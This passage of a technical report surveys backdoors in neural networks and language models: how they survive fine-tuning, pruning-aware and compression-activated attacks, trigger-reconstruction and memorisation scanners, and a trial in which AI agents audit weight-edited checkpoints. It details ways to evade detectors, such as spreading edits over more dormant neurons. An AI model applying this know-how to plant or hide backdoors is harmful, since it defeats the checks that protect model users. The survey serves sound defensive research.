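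The same studies show that backdoors don't always survive further training. Ordinary supervised fine-tuning reduced the success rate of Zhan and colleagues' backdoors from 100% to between 7% and 20%, and almost eliminated some of the simple backdoors in Cui and colleagues' larger models. MetaBackdoor, which is triggered by the length of the input, still worked about 40% of the time after substantial retraining on an unrelated task, according to Help Net Security's *The AI backdoor your security stack is not built to see* (2026).

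*Sleeper Agents* does not show that dormant parameters protect a backdoor, though it is sometimes taken as evidence of this. "Dormant" there describes behaviour that waits for a trigger, and the attackers did not choose which weights would store that behaviour.

### Learning rate, data and frozen layers

A higher learning rate multiplies the effect of the clean gradient. It removes a backdoor faster if clean training opposes it, does nothing when the product is exactly zero, and can strengthen an aligned backdoor. Zhan and colleagues used very different learning rates in their two kinds of training, but the method, data and length also differed, so comparing the two doesn't isolate the effect of the learning rate.

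The training algorithm also matters, especially for separation. If one weight has a steady gradient of 1 and another has 0.001, a plain gradient step with a learning rate of 0.01 moves them by 0.01 and 0.00001. Adam, a popular algorithm for training language models, divides each gradient by its typical recent size, so it moves both by about 0.01. A tiny gradient therefore protects a backdoor much less under Adam, though a weight whose gradient is always exactly zero still doesn't move. The tests in Neurotoxin and Sparse Backdoor used gradient steps without this rescaling, so their results may not carry over to models that developers fine-tune with Adam.

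More training on the same data brings diminishing returns. In Zhan and colleagues' 7-billion-parameter model, 3,000 updates on 5,000 repair records reduced the ordinary backdoor to 20%. Another 3,100 updates on the same records reduced it only to 17%, and after a further run of 800 it was still at 16%. This makes sense if the model already fits those records well, because the clean gradient is then small.

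Training on new data worked much better. In 3,100 updates on 4,871 previously unused records, attack success fell from 17% to 2%. But these were records of unsuccessful repairs, so the improvement may have come from the different kind of record as well as from its novelty. Zhan and colleagues also didn't establish whether the model could still do its job afterwards.

Further training on clean data from the attacker's target task can have opposite effects on different backdoors. Cui and colleagues treat clean film reviews as the hardest test for a backdoor planted in film reviews, and training on them did remove several ordinary backdoors. But they may be the easiest test for P-Trojan, because the attacker chose its trigger to match the gradients these reviews produce. P-Trojan's success rate fell to 67% in the 1.5-billion-parameter model after further training on mathematics and programming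 with no film reviews.

Adding clean film reviews to that later training restored it to 100%. This practice, called *data replay*, is meant to stop a model from forgetting old skills, and it also raised accuracy on film reviews from 81% to 88%. But in the smallest model, the trigger chosen for low backdoor loss fell from 91% to 15% with replay.

Freezing some layers also protected P-Trojan. A frozen weight stays fixed, so it contributes nothing to the change in the backdoor loss. In the 1.5-billion-parameter model, partial freezing kept attack success at 100% and accuracy on the old task, film reviews, at 95%. But the model learned the new task, programming, less well. It solved only 9.8% of the problems, compared with 45.8% when every layer could change.

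Even if a developer freezes the layers that contain a backdoor, training other layers can weaken it, since later layers may stop passing on its signal. An attacker can also design a backdoor that starts working only after someone adapts the model.

### Fine-tuning after an edit to dormant neurons

These experiments differ in how much they control where the backdoor is stored. Neurotoxin excludes the most heavily updated weights, and SDBA also chooses particular layers. Sparse Backdoor specifies both the layers and a direction within them. BadEdit changes selected feed-forward layers. P-Trojan and the ordinary backdoor in Zhan and colleagues' agents are trained without restricting where in the model the behaviour is stored. PersistBD's extra training covers broad groups of weights in every case.

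None of those methods selects neurons for being dormant. Hong and colleagues came closer with backdoors that they edited into image classifiers by hand. These backdoors largely survived a short round of fine-tuning, but the edits favoured neurons that were active on ordinary images.

The first-order rule suggests that Lazarus, Zeng and colleagues' attack on agents, should resist plain gradient steps. Each rewritten neuron has a gate that is meant to stay almost closed on ordinary text. The gate turns a score z into

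z / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

At a score of −10, the gate output is about −0.00045. The gradient on the neuron's outgoing weights is proportional to this output, so it is about 2,200 times smaller than it would be with a gate output of 1. Adam could cancel much of the protection this gives the weights. Fine-tuning also changes the earlier layers, which could alter the internal state on triggered inputs until the gate no longer opens.

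BadEdit provides some evidence about edited language models. Its success rate fell from 69% to 48% in the smallest of Cui and colleagues' three models and barely changed in the other two. Later training on other tasks changed it by no more than three points. The edits also reduced clean accuracy at the start, by more than 20 points in the smallest model, so they are a poor guide to how long a backdoor in truly dormant neurons would last.

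## Experiments on pruning, compression and adaptation

Fine-tuning can leave a backdoor in idle neurons intact because clean data give those neurons almost no gradient. In *Fine-Pruning*, Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2018) tried deleting such neurons from three backdoored networks, one each for recognising faces, spoken digits and traffic signs.

### Deleting idle neurons

The defender runs clean inputs through the network and records the average activation of each neuron in the last convolutional layer. The defender then removes neurons, starting with the least active, until accuracy on clean inputs has dropped by a set amount. When the allowed drop was about four percentage points, attack success fell from 99% to 0% for face recognition, from 77% to 13% for speech recognition and from 98% to 35% for traffic signs. The backdoors kept working until 68% to 82% of the layer's neurons had been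 removed. The first neurons removed had responded to neither clean nor triggered inputs.

An attacker who expects this defence can put the backdoor in neurons that the task needs. Liu and colleagues trained a clean network, removed its idle neurons and trained the rest on poisoned data. They then put the idle neurons back as decoys, with constant terms low enough to keep them inactive. Pruning the least active neurons then removed the decoys first. In the face recogniser, attack success did not fall until clean accuracy was below 23%. In the speech network, cutting attack success to 13% now lowered accuracy by 55 points instead of four.

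The proposed defence against this attacker was to prune the network and then fine-tune it on clean data. Pruning is meant to disable backdoors in idle neurons, and fine-tuning is meant to disable those in busy ones. The table gives attack success rates in per cent.

| Task | Backdoor | No defence | Fine-tuning only | Pruning, then fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces | Ordinary | 100 | 0 | 0 |
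| Faces | Pruning-aware | 99.8 | 0 | 0 |
| Speech | Ordinary | 77.0 | 43.5 | 2.0 |
| Speech | Pruning-aware | 78.0 | 52.0 | 0 |
| Traffic signs | Ordinary | 99.1 | 92.1 | 28.8 |
| Traffic signs | Pruning-aware | 89.9 | 41.9 | 36.6 |

The combined defence lowered clean accuracy by at most 0.2 points. For traffic signs, any wrong label counted as a success for the attacker, so some of the remaining successes may be mistakes that a sticker would cause in any network.

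### Idle or busy neurons

These results suggest that an attacker faces a trade-off. A backdoor in idle neurons is easy to prune but protected from fine-tuning on clean data, while one in busy neurons is hard to prune but exposed to fine-tuning. If so, fine-tuning alone should work better against the pruning-aware backdoor, which uses busy neurons, than against the ordinary one. It did for traffic signs, where attack success after fine-tuning was 42% for the pruning-aware backdoor and 92% for the ordinary one. For faces it erased both backdoors, and for speech it worked slightly worse against the pruning-aware one. Fine-tuning can still disable a backdoor in idle neurons, because their average activation is low but not zero and because changes in other layers can also disable it. Liu and colleagues advise an attacker who expects only fine-tuning to use idle neurons, but their speech results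 favour busy ones.

Later studies further support the claim that busy neurons resist pruning. *Temporal Poisoning* (2026) planted backdoors in spiking networks, whose neurons communicate in brief pulses, using poisoned examples with correct labels. Removing the quietest neurons until accuracy fell by four points left attack success unchanged in three settings. In the others, attack success fell by at most 28 points, and the two largest falls varied so much between runs that they could be due to chance. The paper attributes this resistance to the network having to learn the trigger with neurons already used for clean examples. It did not test fine-tuning, so it provides no evidence on the other half of the trade-off.

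In *Injection, Attack and Erasure* (2025), clean accuracy and attack success both stayed high over a wide range of pruning, then collapsed together. *Backdoor Mitigation in Object Detection via Adversarial Fine-Tuning* (2026) found much the same in networks that locate objects in pictures. In three of them, attack success fell below 50% only at pruning thresholds above 50% to 70%, and by then the networks had largely stopped working. *Backdoor Attacks on Discrete Graph Diffusion Models* (2025) pruned a molecule generator and then fine-tuned it. Attack success was 95% after 10% pruning, 67% after 20% and 54% after 30%, but at 30% the share of valid molecules had fallen to 86%.

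The claim that fine-tuning removes backdoors from busy neurons has weaker support. P-Trojan, whose trigger produces gradients similar to those of clean data, survived fine-tuning even though its attacker did not confine it to idle neurons. *Robust Backdoor Removal by Reconstructing Trigger-Activated Changes in Latent Representation* (2025) estimated how the trigger changes the network's internal activity and used that estimate to choose what to prune. After pruning, attack success was still as high as 70% in one case. Fine-tuning afterwards restored accuracy but often revived the backdoor, in one case to 100% attack success.

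An attacker may also be able to avoid the trade-off. *Towards Backdoor Stealthiness in Model Parameter Space* (2025) found that attacks designed to be inconspicuous in the input were highly vulnerable to defences that change the weights. It introduced Grond, an attack that during training also makes the backdoor less conspicuous in the weights. Grond outperformed earlier attacks when tested against four pruning defences and five based on fine-tuning.

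Most of these papers promote a new attack or a rival defence, which gives the researchers some incentive to make pruning look weak. That incentive is weaker for *TARE* (2026), which compares nine defences. It tested a method that prunes neurons based on their sensitivity to small weight changes. When clean accuracy was allowed to fall by at most two points, average attack success was still 51%. Pruning a fixed 20% cleared the backdoor from five of eight networks, but it lowered clean accuracy by 7.7 points and destroyed two of the eight. A destroyed network can look like a success because it no longer responds to the trigger, so attack success means little without clean accuracy.

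There is less evidence for language models. In *Pruning Strategies for Backdoor Defense in LLMs* (2025), a trigger based on sentence structure still flipped 41.7% of labels after ordinary fine-tuning. The best pruning method for that trigger reduced this to 31.7% with almost no loss of accuracy. Zeng and colleagues, whose Lazarus attack rewrites dormant neurons in agents, accept that these neurons are natural candidates for pruning but note that a given pruning rule may not remove the payload. A rule that removes the neurons least active on ordinary text would probably prune the rewritten neurons early, but one that deletes small weights might well keep them, because the attack can give them large output weights.

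### How compression can switch a backdoor on

People also prune models simply to make them faster or smaller. An attacker who can predict the pruning method can train a model whose backdoor works only after pruning.

Suppose a neuron has weights (4, 3, −2, −1), and pruning keeps the two weights with the largest absolute values in each group of four. An ordinary input is (1, 0, 0, 0), and the trigger changes it to (1, 1, 1, 1). Before pruning, the neuron outputs 4 in both cases, because the last three weights sum to zero. After pruning, the weights are (4, 3, 0, 0), so the ordinary input still gives 4 but the triggered one gives 7.

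The two small weights have no effect on ordinary inputs, so they meet the definition of unused parameters. But here they cancel the backdoor instead of carrying it, and deleting them lets it out. To build a whole network like this, let θ be the released weights and C(θ) the compressed ones. The attacker trains for four goals at once:

- θ gives correct answers on clean inputs.
- θ gives correct answers on triggered inputs.
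- C(θ) gives correct answers on clean inputs.
- C(θ) gives the attacker's answer on triggered inputs.

A search for triggers in the released model can therefore fail even if it happens to try the right one.

*Silent Until Sparse* (Guo, Brau and colleagues, 2026) applied this to a pruning format that recent Nvidia chips support directly. The format keeps two of every four neighbouring weights and can double a network's speed. The attacker first trains the weights that pruning will keep to contain the backdoor. The attacker then fixes those weights and trains the others to hide the backdoor, keeping them small enough that pruning still removes them.

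Some pruning software first reorders the columns of weights so that larger ones survive, which could disrupt the attack. Guo and colleagues prevent this by ensuring that no weight due for removal is larger than the median size in its row. The surviving weights are then the largest half of the row, so no other order can preserve a greater total size, and the attacker can be sure which weights pruning will keep.

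Across ten combinations of network and data, the attack's average success rate was 4.1% in the released models and 99.9% after pruning, with or without reordering. Clean accuracy rose slightly after pruning, from 92.0% to 92.9%, so an ordinary test of the pruned model would not reveal the attack. The success rate of an earlier attack, which did not allow for reordering, fell from 99.4% to 67.9% when the software used reordering.

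Neural Cleanse and a similar detector called ABS did not identify the target class in any of the nine released models. But the backdoor was inactive in those models, so the result doesn't show whether they would find it after pruning. Fine-tuning the pruned models on clean data a tenth the size of the training set left attack success at 99.7% or higher.

### Rounding and low-rank compression

Attackers can exploit quantisation in a similar way. If weights are rounded to the nearest 0.1, any weight between 0.45 and 0.55 becomes 0.5. An attacker can move weights within that range without changing the rounded model. If a neuron has 100 weights of 0.46, rounding adds 0.04 to each, which raises the neuron's sum by 4 when all 100 inputs are 1. In a real attack, the attacker trains the model so that the rounding errors add up on triggered inputs and have little effect on others.

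*Low-rank compression* treats a table of weights as a sum of simple patterns and keeps only the strongest. Evans and Tanner (2026), in *Theory of Minimal Weight Perturbations in Deep Networks*, show how this can change a label. Let m be the correct class's lead over its nearest rival before compression. If the method keeps k patterns, the lead afterwards is

m − Σ σᵢ (δ · uᵢ)(vᵢ · z), summed over the discarded patterns i > k

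Here z is the list of numbers entering the layer, σᵢ is the strength of pattern i, and vᵢ and uᵢ are its input and output directions. The vector δ picks out the difference between the two classes' scores. If one class leads by 5, with −2 coming from the strong patterns and 7 from the weak ones, discarding the weak ones changes the lead to −2 and the label changes.

Evans and Tanner trained networks for each kind of compression, using CIFAR-10, Tiny-ImageNet (photographs in 200 classes) and SQuAD (reading questions). For quantisation, they reproduced an attack that Hong and colleagues published in 2021, which is separate from that group's work on hand-edited classifiers. All scores in the table are percentages.

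| Compression | Network and data | Attack before | Attack after | Clean accuracy before | Clean accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 to 8 bits | ResNet18, CIFAR-10 | 24.4 | 99.6 | 92.6 | 92.3 |
| 32 to 8 bits | VGG16, CIFAR-10 | 12.8 | 12.8 | 86.5 | 86.4 |
| 32 to 4 bits | VGG16, CIFAR-10 | 12.8 | 90.3 | 86.5 | 83.9 |
| Smallest 20% of weights removed | ResNet18, CIFAR-10 | 12.1 | 96.1 | 93.7 | 93.4 |
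| Rank 10 to 8, last layer | ResNet18, CIFAR-10 | 10.0 | 98.4 | 93.7 | 93.3 |
| Rank 200 to 190, last layer | ResNet18, Tiny-ImageNet | 0.7 | 99.4 | 58.3 | 57.2 |
| Smallest 20% of weights removed | Phi-2, SQuAD | 32.0 | 99.5 | 90.0 | 64.5 |
| Rank 2,560 to 1,500 | Phi-2, SQuAD | 45.5 | 86.0 | 84.0 | 77.5 |

With ten classes, a score of about 10% probably comes only from images that already belonged to the target class. The image attacks were therefore mostly well hidden before compression, although the attack on ResNet18 was less well hidden in the quantisation test.

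The attacks on Phi-2, a small language model, were much less convincing, because they already succeeded on between a third and a half of triggered questions before compression, and pruning lowered the model's accuracy by more than 25 points. For RoBERTa, another language model, the paper reports identical results for pruning and low-rank compression, to two decimal places, so at least one set is probably wrong.

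Compression also fails to protect against a backdoor that is active from the start. In control networks that Evans and Tanner trained to misbehave at every level of compression, removing the smallest half of the weights left attack success above 95% on CIFAR-10. An attacker who prepares for compression can therefore build a backdoor that works both before and after it, or one that becomes active only afterwards.

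### When compression is provably too mild

A small enough change to the weights can't change a label. If L is the fastest rate at which the list of class scores can change as the weights change, then a total weight change of size ‖Δθ‖ can reduce the correct class's lead by at most √2 L‖Δθ‖. The √2 allows for one score falling while another rises. On an input where the correct class leads by m, a compression-activated backdoor provably fails if

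‖Δθ‖ < m / (√2 L)

Evans and Tanner tested this on one image and one ResNet18 with a backdoor that pruning activates. The lead was 2.55 and L was about 564, so the threshold was about 0.0032. Pruning 10% of the weights changed them by 0.0020, which is below the threshold. At 11% the guarantee no longer held, but the label did not change until 17%.

Pruning 10% of the weights is not safe in general. In the main experiment with the same kind of network, it gave an average attack success rate of 41% with a standard deviation of 49 points over five runs, so the backdoor must already have worked in some of them. On Tiny-ImageNet, pruning 10% gave an attack success rate of 98.6%.

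The guarantee also depends on L being a true upper limit on the slope. In the experiment, L was an estimate of the slope at the original weights, and the slope could be steeper between those and the compressed weights. A defender also can't apply the formula directly, because it requires the lead on a triggered input and the defender doesn't know the trigger. The lead on clean images can't be used instead, since an attacker could leave triggered images much closer to the decision boundary.

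The paper gives an exact minimum for the weight change needed to alter the label when only one layer is modified. Its size is |d| / |z|, where z is the layer's input and d is the required change in its output. This assumes that the later layers are locally reversible, meaning that one can work back from their output to their input. In one layer of a five-layer test network, the formula gave a minimum of 0.104, and training produced a sufficient change of 0.110.

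### Backdoors that adaptation completes

A user can also set off a backdoor by adapting a model to a new task. In *visual prompt learning*, the user leaves the downloaded network, called the backbone, unchanged and trains a border of pixels to add around every image. *BadBone* (Yang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) plants backdoors that need both this border and a trigger. The attacker first trains a border as the victim would, then trains the backbone to misclassify images with both the border and the trigger. The attacker repeats these two steps so that the backdoor will also work with a border the attacker has never seen.

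This differs somewhat from the compression attacks, because the border supplies part of the input that triggers the behaviour and no weights are removed to uncover it.

On ResNet50 adapted to CIFAR-10, the attack succeeded 98.7% of the time, against 12.4% for a clean backbone with the same trigger. When Yang and colleagues ran triggered images through backdoored backbones without a border, 0.10% landed in the target class, the same as for clean ones and the share expected by chance with 1,000 classes. However, the paper also reports that the ResNet50 backbone misclassified 24.2% of triggered images, although its stated accuracy implies errors on 28.0% of clean images. A white patch is unlikely to make a network more accurate, so the evidence that the trigger does nothing by itself may contain an error.

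The attack also left signs that a careful user might notice. ResNet50's accuracy on its original task fell from 76.2% to 72.0%. Its accuracy on the new task rose from 51.6% to 91.0%, because the attacker had also trained it on similar images. The attacker must know roughly what the new task will be. When Yang and colleagues prepared a backbone with photographs of faces and then adapted it to CIFAR-10, the attack succeeded 79% of the time, but accuracy on clean images was 11.5%, close to guessing.

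Yang and colleagues ran the three detectors in their study on the adapted models, when the backdoor was no longer dormant. Help Net Security's *This AI model backdoor attack stays hidden until you customize the model* is therefore wrong about these detectors when it says that security scans missed the backdoor because they examined it while it was dormant. Neural Cleanse and ABS classified all six models as clean. MNTD takes a vote among 50 classifiers trained to recognise backdoored networks. At least 98% of these classifiers flagged the two models built on BiT, a larger pre-trained network, but only 2% to 40% flagged the four ResNet models.

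Attempts to repair the backbone before adaptation did little better. Fine-tuning it with a cleaned copy as a guide left attack success on ResNet50 at 99.1%. Pruning channels with unusually strong effects stopped the attack on ResNet18 but lowered accuracy on the new task from 77.5% to 52.1%.

Fine-tuning can also complete a backdoor. In *Dormant Backdoor*, Li, Wang and colleagues simulate several steps of the victim's training using only ImageNet, a large public collection of photographs, without access to the victim's data. They choose the starting weights so that those steps strengthen the backdoor. On five image datasets, attack success was below 1% before the victim's fine-tuning and above 99% afterwards. These tests all used one type of network and one resource-efficient fine-tuning method, so other training methods might not activate the backdoor as reliably.

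### Testing the version that will run

A security test should examine the model in the form in which it will run, after any compression and adaptation. Guo and colleagues recommend repeating backdoor checks after pruning and any fine-tuning. A public repository can't do this for its users, because each may compress or adapt the same file differently. Users would also need to repeat the checks after every later change, including any rounding their software applies automatically when loading the model.

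Clean accuracy is not enough to detect the backdoor, as the pruned models in *Silent Until Sparse* scored slightly higher than the released ones. Comparing the outputs of the two versions would be more informative, since the released model still gives correct outputs on triggered inputs and the pruned one doesn't. But this difference appears only on triggered inputs, and running both versions on live traffic to catch it would give up the savings from compression.

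Testing the final version of a model can in principle reveal a dormant backdoor, but the tester still has to find an unknown trigger or recognise the backdoor's traces in the weights. In the BadBone trials, the detectors missed most of the backdoors even when they had the right version of the model.

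## Trials of scanners, audits and comparison with original weights

A backdoor detector relies on some trace of tampering, such as an unusually small trigger, a memorised training example or a few outsized weights. An attack that doesn't leave that trace will evade the detector, so the choice of trace matters as much as the detector's score.

### Reconstructing the trigger

Researchers tried Neural Cleanse, which tries to reconstruct a backdoor's trigger from the model, on several of the image attacks described earlier. Wang, Yao and colleagues explain in *Neural Cleanse* that a backdoor is a shortcut into the target class. Adding a small sticker to any image is enough to make the model assign it to that class, while getting every image assigned to an ordinary class usually takes a much larger change.

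For each class, the defender searches for a pattern Δ and a mask m that change every pixel to

(1 − m) × old value + m × Δ

The mask is 0 where the image is unchanged and 1 where the pattern replaces it. For each class, the search finds the smallest mask that makes the network assign all the clean images to that class. If one class needs a far smaller mask than the others, it is probably the backdoor's target. The defender needs the weights and some correctly labelled images, but does not need images containing the trigger.

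Neural Cleanse assumes that the trigger covers few pixels and that most classes have no backdoor. *Checkerboard* (2026) spreads a faint trigger over the whole image. Neural Cleanse flags models that score above 2 on its index, and the paper's two models scored 0.96 and 1.12. *Enhancing All-to-X Backdoor Attacks with Optimized Target Class Mapping* (2025) uses several target classes, so no single class stands out.

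Neural Cleanse also had trouble with models that match images to text. *CLIP-Inspector* (2026), which proposes a rival detector, reports that Neural Cleanse found triggers that worked more than 99% of the time even in a clean model. But the trigger for the target class was smaller in the backdoored models than in the clean one, so its size may still have helped to tell them apart.

*Robust Backdoor Removal by Reconstructing Trigger-Activated Changes in Latent Representation* moves the search from the pixels to the features that enter the last layer. For each class k, it finds the shortest vector s for which

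(wₖ − wⱼ) · (x + s) ≥ 0

for every clean image's features x and every other class j, where wⱼ are the weights that produce the score for class j. Adding s therefore sends every clean image to class k. The method then measures how many standard deviations each class's vector is below the average length.

The method identified the target class for all six attacks tested on each of three image datasets. On CIFAR-10, the target class scored between −2.35 and −2.92, while the lowest class in a clean network scored −1.48. But the cut-off was −2 for two datasets and −3.5 for Tiny-ImageNet, where the lowest class in the clean network scored −2.45. A cut-off of −2 would have wrongly flagged that network. Each dataset also had only one clean network, which is too few to estimate how often the method raises false alarms.

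Every attack in that test had one target class, which suits the method. Suppose t of ten classes are targets with equally short vectors, and the other vectors are all equally long. Each target then scores

−√((10 − t) / t)

This is −3 for one target, −2 for two and about −1.5 for three. An attacker with three targets could therefore keep this value above a cut-off of −2, no matter how short the vectors were.

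Searching for triggers is much harder in language models. A vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about 3 × 10¹³ three-token triggers, and the attacker's output can be any text instead of one of ten labels. *Discovering Backdoor Triggers* used the model's internal activity to look for triggers defined by meaning, such as the year being 2028. Its methods worked on toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

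### Extracting memorised training examples

Microsoft's scanner of February 2026 narrows the search by getting the model to repeat its own training data. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, found that backdoored language models often memorise the poisoned examples more strongly than the clean ones. The scanner works in four steps:

- It gives the model only the marker that opens a user's turn and generates 510 outputs under different settings. Some of them reproduce poisoned examples, including the trigger.
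- It collects pieces of text that recur in these outputs.
- It puts each piece in front of a few ordinary prompts and scores the effect. A likely trigger makes the model's output more predictable and its usual reply less likely. The rest of the prompt also draws little information from the trigger.
- It tests the ten best candidates on further prompts and flags the model if any of them changes its behaviour enough.

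The scanner flagged 36 of 41 models with a backdoor that produced a fixed sentence, and none of 13 clean models. With so few clean models, the true false-positive rate could still be as high as about 21%. In the five backdoored models it missed, either the trigger was missing from the recurring text or the scoring step ranked it too low.

Six other models inserted security flaws into code when triggered. The scanner found working triggers for five of them, though one of these triggers looked nothing like the original. The scanner doesn't need to find the exact trigger, because partial versions often work too. In the smallest model, a single token from the trigger set off the backdoor about half the time.

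Bullwinkel and colleagues say that the scanner needs no knowledge of the attacker's target behaviour, which is true of its search for triggers. The last step, however, used one test for fixed sentences and another for insecure code. A scanner that didn't check for insecure code might find the right trigger and still pass the model.

Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) says its scanner works best when the trigger always produces the same response. The trigger must also be fixed text that the model has memorised. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, found only weak evidence of memorisation in a backdoor they had trained. An attacker who edits finished weights may leave even less to extract, since the model never trains on poisoned conversations in the usual way. Lazarus, which rewrites dormant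 neurons, is one such attack, and two of the scanner's authors also worked on it.

*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) adds that the scanner can't certify a large frontier model. The models in its tests had at most 14 billion parameters, and the scanner doesn't examine an agent's external memory or surrounding software.

### Reading activations

A trigger also changes activity inside the model. *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering* (Chen, Carvalho and colleagues, 2018) describes a way to use this to look for poisoned training examples. Clustering the activity can separate images of a stop sign from other images that have the same label only because of a sticker. The defender needs the training data to use this method.

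*LLM Forensics* (2026) studied backdoors that make a language model switch languages. It used *sparse autoencoders*, auxiliary networks that break a model's activity into features that are easier to interpret. Some features distinguished triggered prompts from others almost perfectly, but finding them required triggered prompts. Many of them also had little effect on the behaviour, so disabling them rarely stopped the model from switching languages.

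Haselhorst and colleagues' method needs neither the trigger nor the training data. The defender takes a public model believed to be clean and trains it to reproduce the suspect model's activations on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. These prompts almost certainly don't include the trigger, so the public model learns the suspect model's ordinary behaviour but not its hidden behaviour. The defender then runs both models on a larger set of prompts and checks where their activations differ most.

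One backdoored model quoted a fictional villain when a user was obsessively enthusiastic about the Harry Potter books. The difference between the models was 204 standard deviations above its average for ordinary prompts when the prompt contained the trigger, and 3.7 above when the prompt only came close to it.

A defender who doesn't know the trigger has to rely largely on such near misses, which sometimes gave a much weaker signal. For two of the four backdoors that Haselhorst and colleagues trained themselves, near misses averaged less than one standard deviation above ordinary prompts. The researchers also included a few groups of prompts in the test set because they were close to triggers. They argue that any large collection would contain similar prompts, but this is more plausible when the trigger is a popular book series than when it is the name of an obscure server. Some prompts will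 always rank highest, even for a clean model, so an auditor still has to work out whether the top-ranked prompts indicate a backdoor.

### The Lazarus detection trial

Zeng and colleagues, who developed Lazarus, tested whether the attack can be detected from the edited weights. They gathered 114 edited checkpoints, 38 versions of each of three language models, and 103 unedited public checkpoints, including the three original models. The detectors had no original to compare with a suspect file.

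Two AI agents, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, audited every checkpoint. Each audit was a new session of up to two hours in which the agent could inspect the weights and run the model. The researchers withheld the attack code, the trigger and the location of the edit. The agent could label the checkpoint tampered with, clean or undecided.

| Auditor | Checkpoints | Called edited | Called clean | No decision |
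|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 114 edited | 83 (73%) | 0 | 31 (27%) |
| GPT-6 Astra | 103 clean | 1 (1%) | 0 | 102 (99%) |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 114 edited | 64 (56%) | 47 (41%) | 3 (3%) |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 103 clean | 2 (2%) | 96 (93%) | 5 (5%) |

Four failed audits count as no decision. Astra never labelled a checkpoint clean, so a buyer who required a clean verdict would have rejected every model. Its flags were much more useful, because it flagged 73% of the edited checkpoints and only one clean one. Opus labelled more checkpoints clean, but about a third of those were edited. Counting only flags, the distinguishing advantage was 0.72 for Astra and 0.54 for Opus. Each agent audited each checkpoint once, so the trial didn't measure how much the verdicts would vary across repeated audits.

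In an earlier exploratory audit, Claude Opus 5 found all seven edited neurons in one model and recovered the marker used as a payload. But an example in Claude's instructions happened to name one of those neurons. In a second session, on the clean version of the model, Claude mistook a normal activity pattern for tampering.

Zeng and colleagues also built a simple statistical classifier from five measurements of the last feed-forward layer. Three of these follow from how Lazarus works and describe the neuron with the largest outgoing weights:

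- how closely its two sets of incoming weights point in the same direction
- how closely its outgoing weights point towards one particular token
- how large its outgoing weights are

Two more measurements came from studying how an AI model recognised edited checkpoints. Both cover every neuron in the layer. One combines the sizes of each neuron's three sets of weights and flags unusually high or low totals. The other ranks the neurons by each size separately and flags any neuron near the top or bottom of all three rankings.

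The researchers fitted the classifier to 151 checkpoints and tested it on the other 66, of which 35 were edited and 31 clean.

| Measurements | Edited checkpoints caught | Clean checkpoints wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Direction of incoming weights | 77.1% | 12.9% |
| Direction towards one token | 77.1% | 9.7% |
| Size of outgoing weights | 71.4% | 16.1% |
| These three together | 80.0% | 9.7% |
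| Combined size | 82.9% | 45.2% |
| Size rankings | 85.7% | 32.3% |
| These two together | 91.4% | 32.3% |
| All five | 91.4% | 9.7% |

The full classifier caught 32 of the 35 edited checkpoints and wrongly flagged three of the 31 clean ones, a distinguishing advantage of 0.82. With so few checkpoints, the true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from 77% to 98%, and the false-positive rate from 2% to 26%.

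The test also favoured the classifier, because the edited checkpoints it was tested on came from the same attack as those it had learned from. Many differed only in their training settings. All the edited checkpoints derived from three models, while most of the clean ones were other models, so the classifier may have partly learned to recognise those three. A fairer test would leave out one of the three models when fitting the classifier, or use a different attack.

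### Scanning a large repository

Even an accurate detector can produce mostly false alarms if tampering is rare. Let p be the share of checkpoints that someone has tampered with, t the share of those that the detector catches, and f the share of clean checkpoints that it wrongly flags. The chance that a flagged checkpoint is really tampered with is

pt / (pt + (1 − p)f)

If one checkpoint in 10,000 were tampered with and the classifier performed as it did in the trial, then among a million checkpoints it would catch about 91 of the 100 bad ones and wrongly flag about 96,800 good ones. Only about one flag in 1,060 would be correct.

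For half of the flags to be correct, the false-positive rate would have to be about one in 11,000. By the 3/n rule, showing that a detector achieves this rate would require testing it on about 33,000 clean checkpoints without a false alarm, but the trial tested the classifier on 31.

At Astra's detection and false-alarm rates, about one in 134 checkpoints it flagged would have been tampered with, although this estimate is weak because it rests on a single false alarm. A repository could run the classifier first and have Astra audit the checkpoints it flagged. If the two made mistakes independently, about one in 15 checkpoints flagged by both would have been tampered with. However, they may well make the same mistakes, since an unusual but harmless neuron could cause a false alarm in both.

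The results would be more useful to an investigator who already had reason to suspect a model. If the chance of tampering were 10% before the scan, a flag from the classifier would raise it to about 51%.

### Attackers who know the detector

These rates come from an attack that didn't try to avoid the detector. In ITPro's *Microsoft says small tweaks to model weights could create AI 'sleeper agents'*, Kevin Kirkwood, chief information security officer at the security company Exabeam, argues that catching experimental edits doesn't show that a scanner can reliably detect an attacker who designs around it. He also complains that Microsoft's announcement gave no detection rates, false-positive rates or costs. The research paper does report the rates, but it doesn't test the detector against an attacker who adapts.

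One of the five measurements checks whether a neuron's two sets of incoming weights point the same way, because the direct calculation in Lazarus makes them identical. An attacker could try to evade this check by skipping the calculation, since the attack usually works without it. The trial did not test this, because every edited checkpoint in it used the calculation, at least as a starting point.

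An attacker could also spread the work over more neurons. Zeng and colleagues prove that, if a command of P tokens uses exactly P neurons, every edited neuron must satisfy

G × U × D ≥ γ / √(|h₁|⁴ + … + |h_P|⁴)

G and U are the sizes of the neuron's two sets of incoming weights, and D is the size of its outgoing weights. The vectors h₁ to h_P are the layer's inputs at each step of the command, and γ measures how strong and independent the neurons' combined effects are. If the right-hand side is larger than G × U × D for every ordinary neuron, a simple threshold will find every edited neuron.

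When N neurons together produce the same total effect, the theorem guarantees only that the largest product is at least some amount proportional to 1/N. Using 70 neurons instead of seven would therefore cut the guaranteed minimum to a tenth. The actual products might not fall that far, and the theorem covers a simple threshold, not the five-measurement classifier. But the models have plenty of dormant neurons, so an attacker could easily try using more of them.

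Microsoft's scanner has a similar weakness. Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could train a backdoor to ignore partial or inexact triggers.

Haselhorst and colleagues tested the method against an attacker who knew it and trained the backdoored model to keep its activations close to those of the public model. They report that this couldn't hide the signal without weakening the backdoor. The result is encouraging, but they tried only one strategy, and other attackers may find better ones. For some kinds of network, the cryptographic proofs described earlier rule out any efficient detector that works from the weights alone.

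### Comparison with the original weights

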